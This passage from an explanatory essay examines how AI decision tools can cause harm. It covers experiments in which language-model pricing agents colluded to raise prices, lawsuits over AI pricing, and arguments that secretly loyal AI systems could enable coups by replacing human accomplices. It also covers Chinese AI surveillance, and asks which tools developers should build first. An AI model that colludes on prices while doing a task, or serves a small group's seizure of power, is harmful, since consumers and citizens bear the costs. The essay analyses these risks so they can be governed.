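Using models of different sizes didn't prevent collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices further than two, though they took longer. A third seller lowers the competitive price, which probably leaves more room above it. This kind of collusion is therefore more likely where two or three similar firms serve an area, such as petrol stations on the same road, than in a crowded online market.

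Some evidence from real markets is consistent with this. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and others, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors used them.

Consumers have begun to sue over AI pricing. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes a proposed class action that accuses petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP of using an AI tool to inflate prices. Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026) reports that another lawsuit accused McDonald's in October of using AI tools to fix menu prices. Both claims are still allegations. Even if they are true, the sellers may not have raised prices the way the independent agents in the experiments did, because sellers that share a pricing tool could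 coordinate more simply.

### Power with fewer accomplices

People who want to seize power, or keep it illegally, have usually needed many soldiers, officials and informers to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this need. They worry especially about AI systems secretly loyal to a few people, and about leaders with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

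Decision tools could replace several kinds of accomplice. A planning system could do the work of a general staff, such as deciding which ministries and power stations to occupy first. A monitoring system could read messages that would otherwise take thousands of informers to collect and sort. A forecasting system could estimate where resistance will start, so a small loyal force could get there first.

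Each person a plot needs might expose it. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 60% chance. Real accomplices influence one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread. AI systems might also refuse illegal orders, but that depends on who trains them and whether the plotters can retrain them.

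Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* makes a similar argument about propaganda. The more a government distorts the truth, the more opposition it provokes and the fewer people are willing to help it. Automated labour could weaken that limit.

The best-known documented cases of governments using AI for harmful aims are in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They drew on 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. This is good evidence that monitoring tools can help a government keep control, but the contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before governments had today's language models.

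More recent reports show language models being used for the same work. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to show how the Chinese Communist Party automates censorship and tries to suppress dissent before it spreads. Yeung's CNN article on the findings, *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, reports that the government also uses AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), language models are starting to take over the command-centre work of coordinating police units.

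Other governments can buy some of this technology. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes internal documents from Geedge Networks that record the company's exports of surveillance systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Geedge's researchers also explored how language models could combine huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories. Job advertisements and research minutes are better evidence of what officials and companies want than of what their systems achieve.

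A monitoring system doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for repression. In a city of a million people with 100 protest organisers, a system that classifies 99% of people correctly would flag 99 organisers and about 10,000 others. That list would be of little use to police who had to justify each arrest in court, but very useful to a government willing to question everyone on it. Fear of appearing on the list might also keep other people at home.

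### Who pays for a better forecast

A founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which means the money almost quintupled each month on average. Alexander believes the story, but it rests on the founder's word, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete with him.

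The gains came from the traders who took the other side of those bets. A contract pays out a fixed sum, so before fees one trader's profit is another's loss. If a well-informed trader spends £500 on 1,000 contracts that are really worth 60p each, the trader gains £100 on average and the sellers lose £100. Astral Codex Ten expects that if AI forecasters keep improving, they will end up competing for sports fans' money. The losers chose to bet, though, and such trading makes prices more accurate, which helps everyone who consults them.

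Similar gains are harder to defend when the losers don't know they are making a bet. Suppose riverside homes are worth £200,000 each without the flood barrier and £260,000 with it. The owners think there is a 20% chance that the council will approve it, so they will sell for £212,000. A developer's forecasting system correctly puts the chance at 80%, which makes the homes worth £248,000 on average. The developer gains £36,000 per home at the owners' expense, and nobody is safer from flooding. If the owners had seen and believed the same forecast, they would have asked for £248,000.

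### Whether harmful users are rare enough

80,000 Hours accepts that people could misuse decision tools but guesses that malicious actors are uncommon. It thinks most harmful decisions come from the misjudgments and failed agreements that these tools are meant to prevent. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries often go to war because they can't share information or make reliable commitments. If so, a system that could verify a ceasefire would help both sides. Forethought similarly attributes most of the risk of human extinction to errors by powerful people who don't want it.

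This is a good reason to expect that most uses will be beneficial, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harm. If 99 groups each do one unit of good with a tool and one group does harm with it, society gains overall only when the harm is less than 99 units. A price-fixing petrol station would probably do far less harm than that, but a successful coup could do far more. Neither organisation offers data on how unequal the harms are.

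A count of malicious people also leaves out harm that nobody intends. The merchants who use pricing agents, for example, may all be acting in good faith. Forethought makes the same point about motivated reasoning, with the example of a company that trains an AI on something like its own profits without recognising the bias this could create.

Both organisations also hope that wide access will stop any one group from gaining too much power. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. An opposition party with good forecasting and monitoring tools might notice preparations for a coup that it would otherwise miss.

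Wide access protects people who can use what they learn, as the homeowners could, but it does much less for people who lack alternatives or power. A driver who knows that every local petrol station charges too much still has to fill up, and a protester who knows about the cameras can't turn them off. Wide access can even cause the harm, since the German margins rose only where all the local competitors had pricing algorithms. It also gives the tools to the rare group that could do the most damage.

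### Choosing which tools to build

Some tools are easier to misuse than others, and wide access does more to limit the damage from some than from others:

| Tool | Helpful use | Harmful use | What wide access does for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Exposes false claims | Gives false authority to a biased verdict | Lets them check the claim with another tool |
| Forecasting | Prepares a city for floods | Finds underpriced homes or likely protests | Helps if they can act on the forecast |
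| Negotiation | Finds a deal that suits everyone affected | Finds a deal at outsiders' expense | Helps only if they have a seat at the talks |
| Persuasion | Wins support for true claims | Wins support for false ones | Lets them reply, but the richest side can say most |

80,000 Hours considers fact-checking much safer to build than strategic planning or persuasion tools, but whoever controls an official fact-checker can abuse it. Forethought warns that laws against AI falsehoods could be used to push political agendas, and suggests having institutions with different political affiliations verify AI methods.

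Negotiation tools are harder to judge, because the same software can help two countries avoid a war or two contractors divide up a city's building work between themselves. 80,000 Hours cites Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argues that cooperation among everyone is better than everyone acting alone, but more coordination within one group can hurt the rest. Before a council pays for such a tool, it can ask who the deal would hurt and whether those people are taking part in the negotiation.

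Persuasion tools are the riskiest of the four unless they work much better for true claims than for false ones. Forethought proposes measuring this difference, and noted in 2024 that models in one test seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. That is encouraging, but a propagandist could still use a tool that works better for true claims if it makes false ones persuasive enough.

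Developers can use such comparisons to decide what to build first. 80,000 Hours recommends projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous abilities, and that are more useful for good purposes than bad ones. But general-purpose models can already do many harmful tasks. Fish and colleagues needed only an off-the-shelf model and ordinary business instructions, so not building price-fixing software would not have prevented their result. Choosing what to build first is more promising for defences that would otherwise arrive late, such as software that helps a competition authority notice when local prices rise together without a rise in costs.

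Access controls, such as identity checks and refusals, can block openly harmful requests, but a pricing agent may cause harm without ever receiving one. They also have little effect on a government that can build its own models or buy surveillance systems from abroad. If one company or ministry decides who may use the strongest tools, it gains the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Controls make the most sense for a few especially dangerous abilities, with several independent bodies overseeing whoever keeps access.

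Pricing agents need different rules. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so regulators could require such instructions and then check the resulting prices. Their other results support limiting the data that rivals share and looking more closely at mergers that leave a market with fewer sellers or with sellers that are more alike. Firms would also be responsible for what their agents do. In a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

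In the river city, broad access would mean giving the downstream district the council's street-by-street flood forecasts and enough time to get forecasts of its own. Residents could then see what the plan would do to their homes, but the majority could still approve it. To prevent that, residents would need seats on the deciding body or a right to challenge the plan in court.
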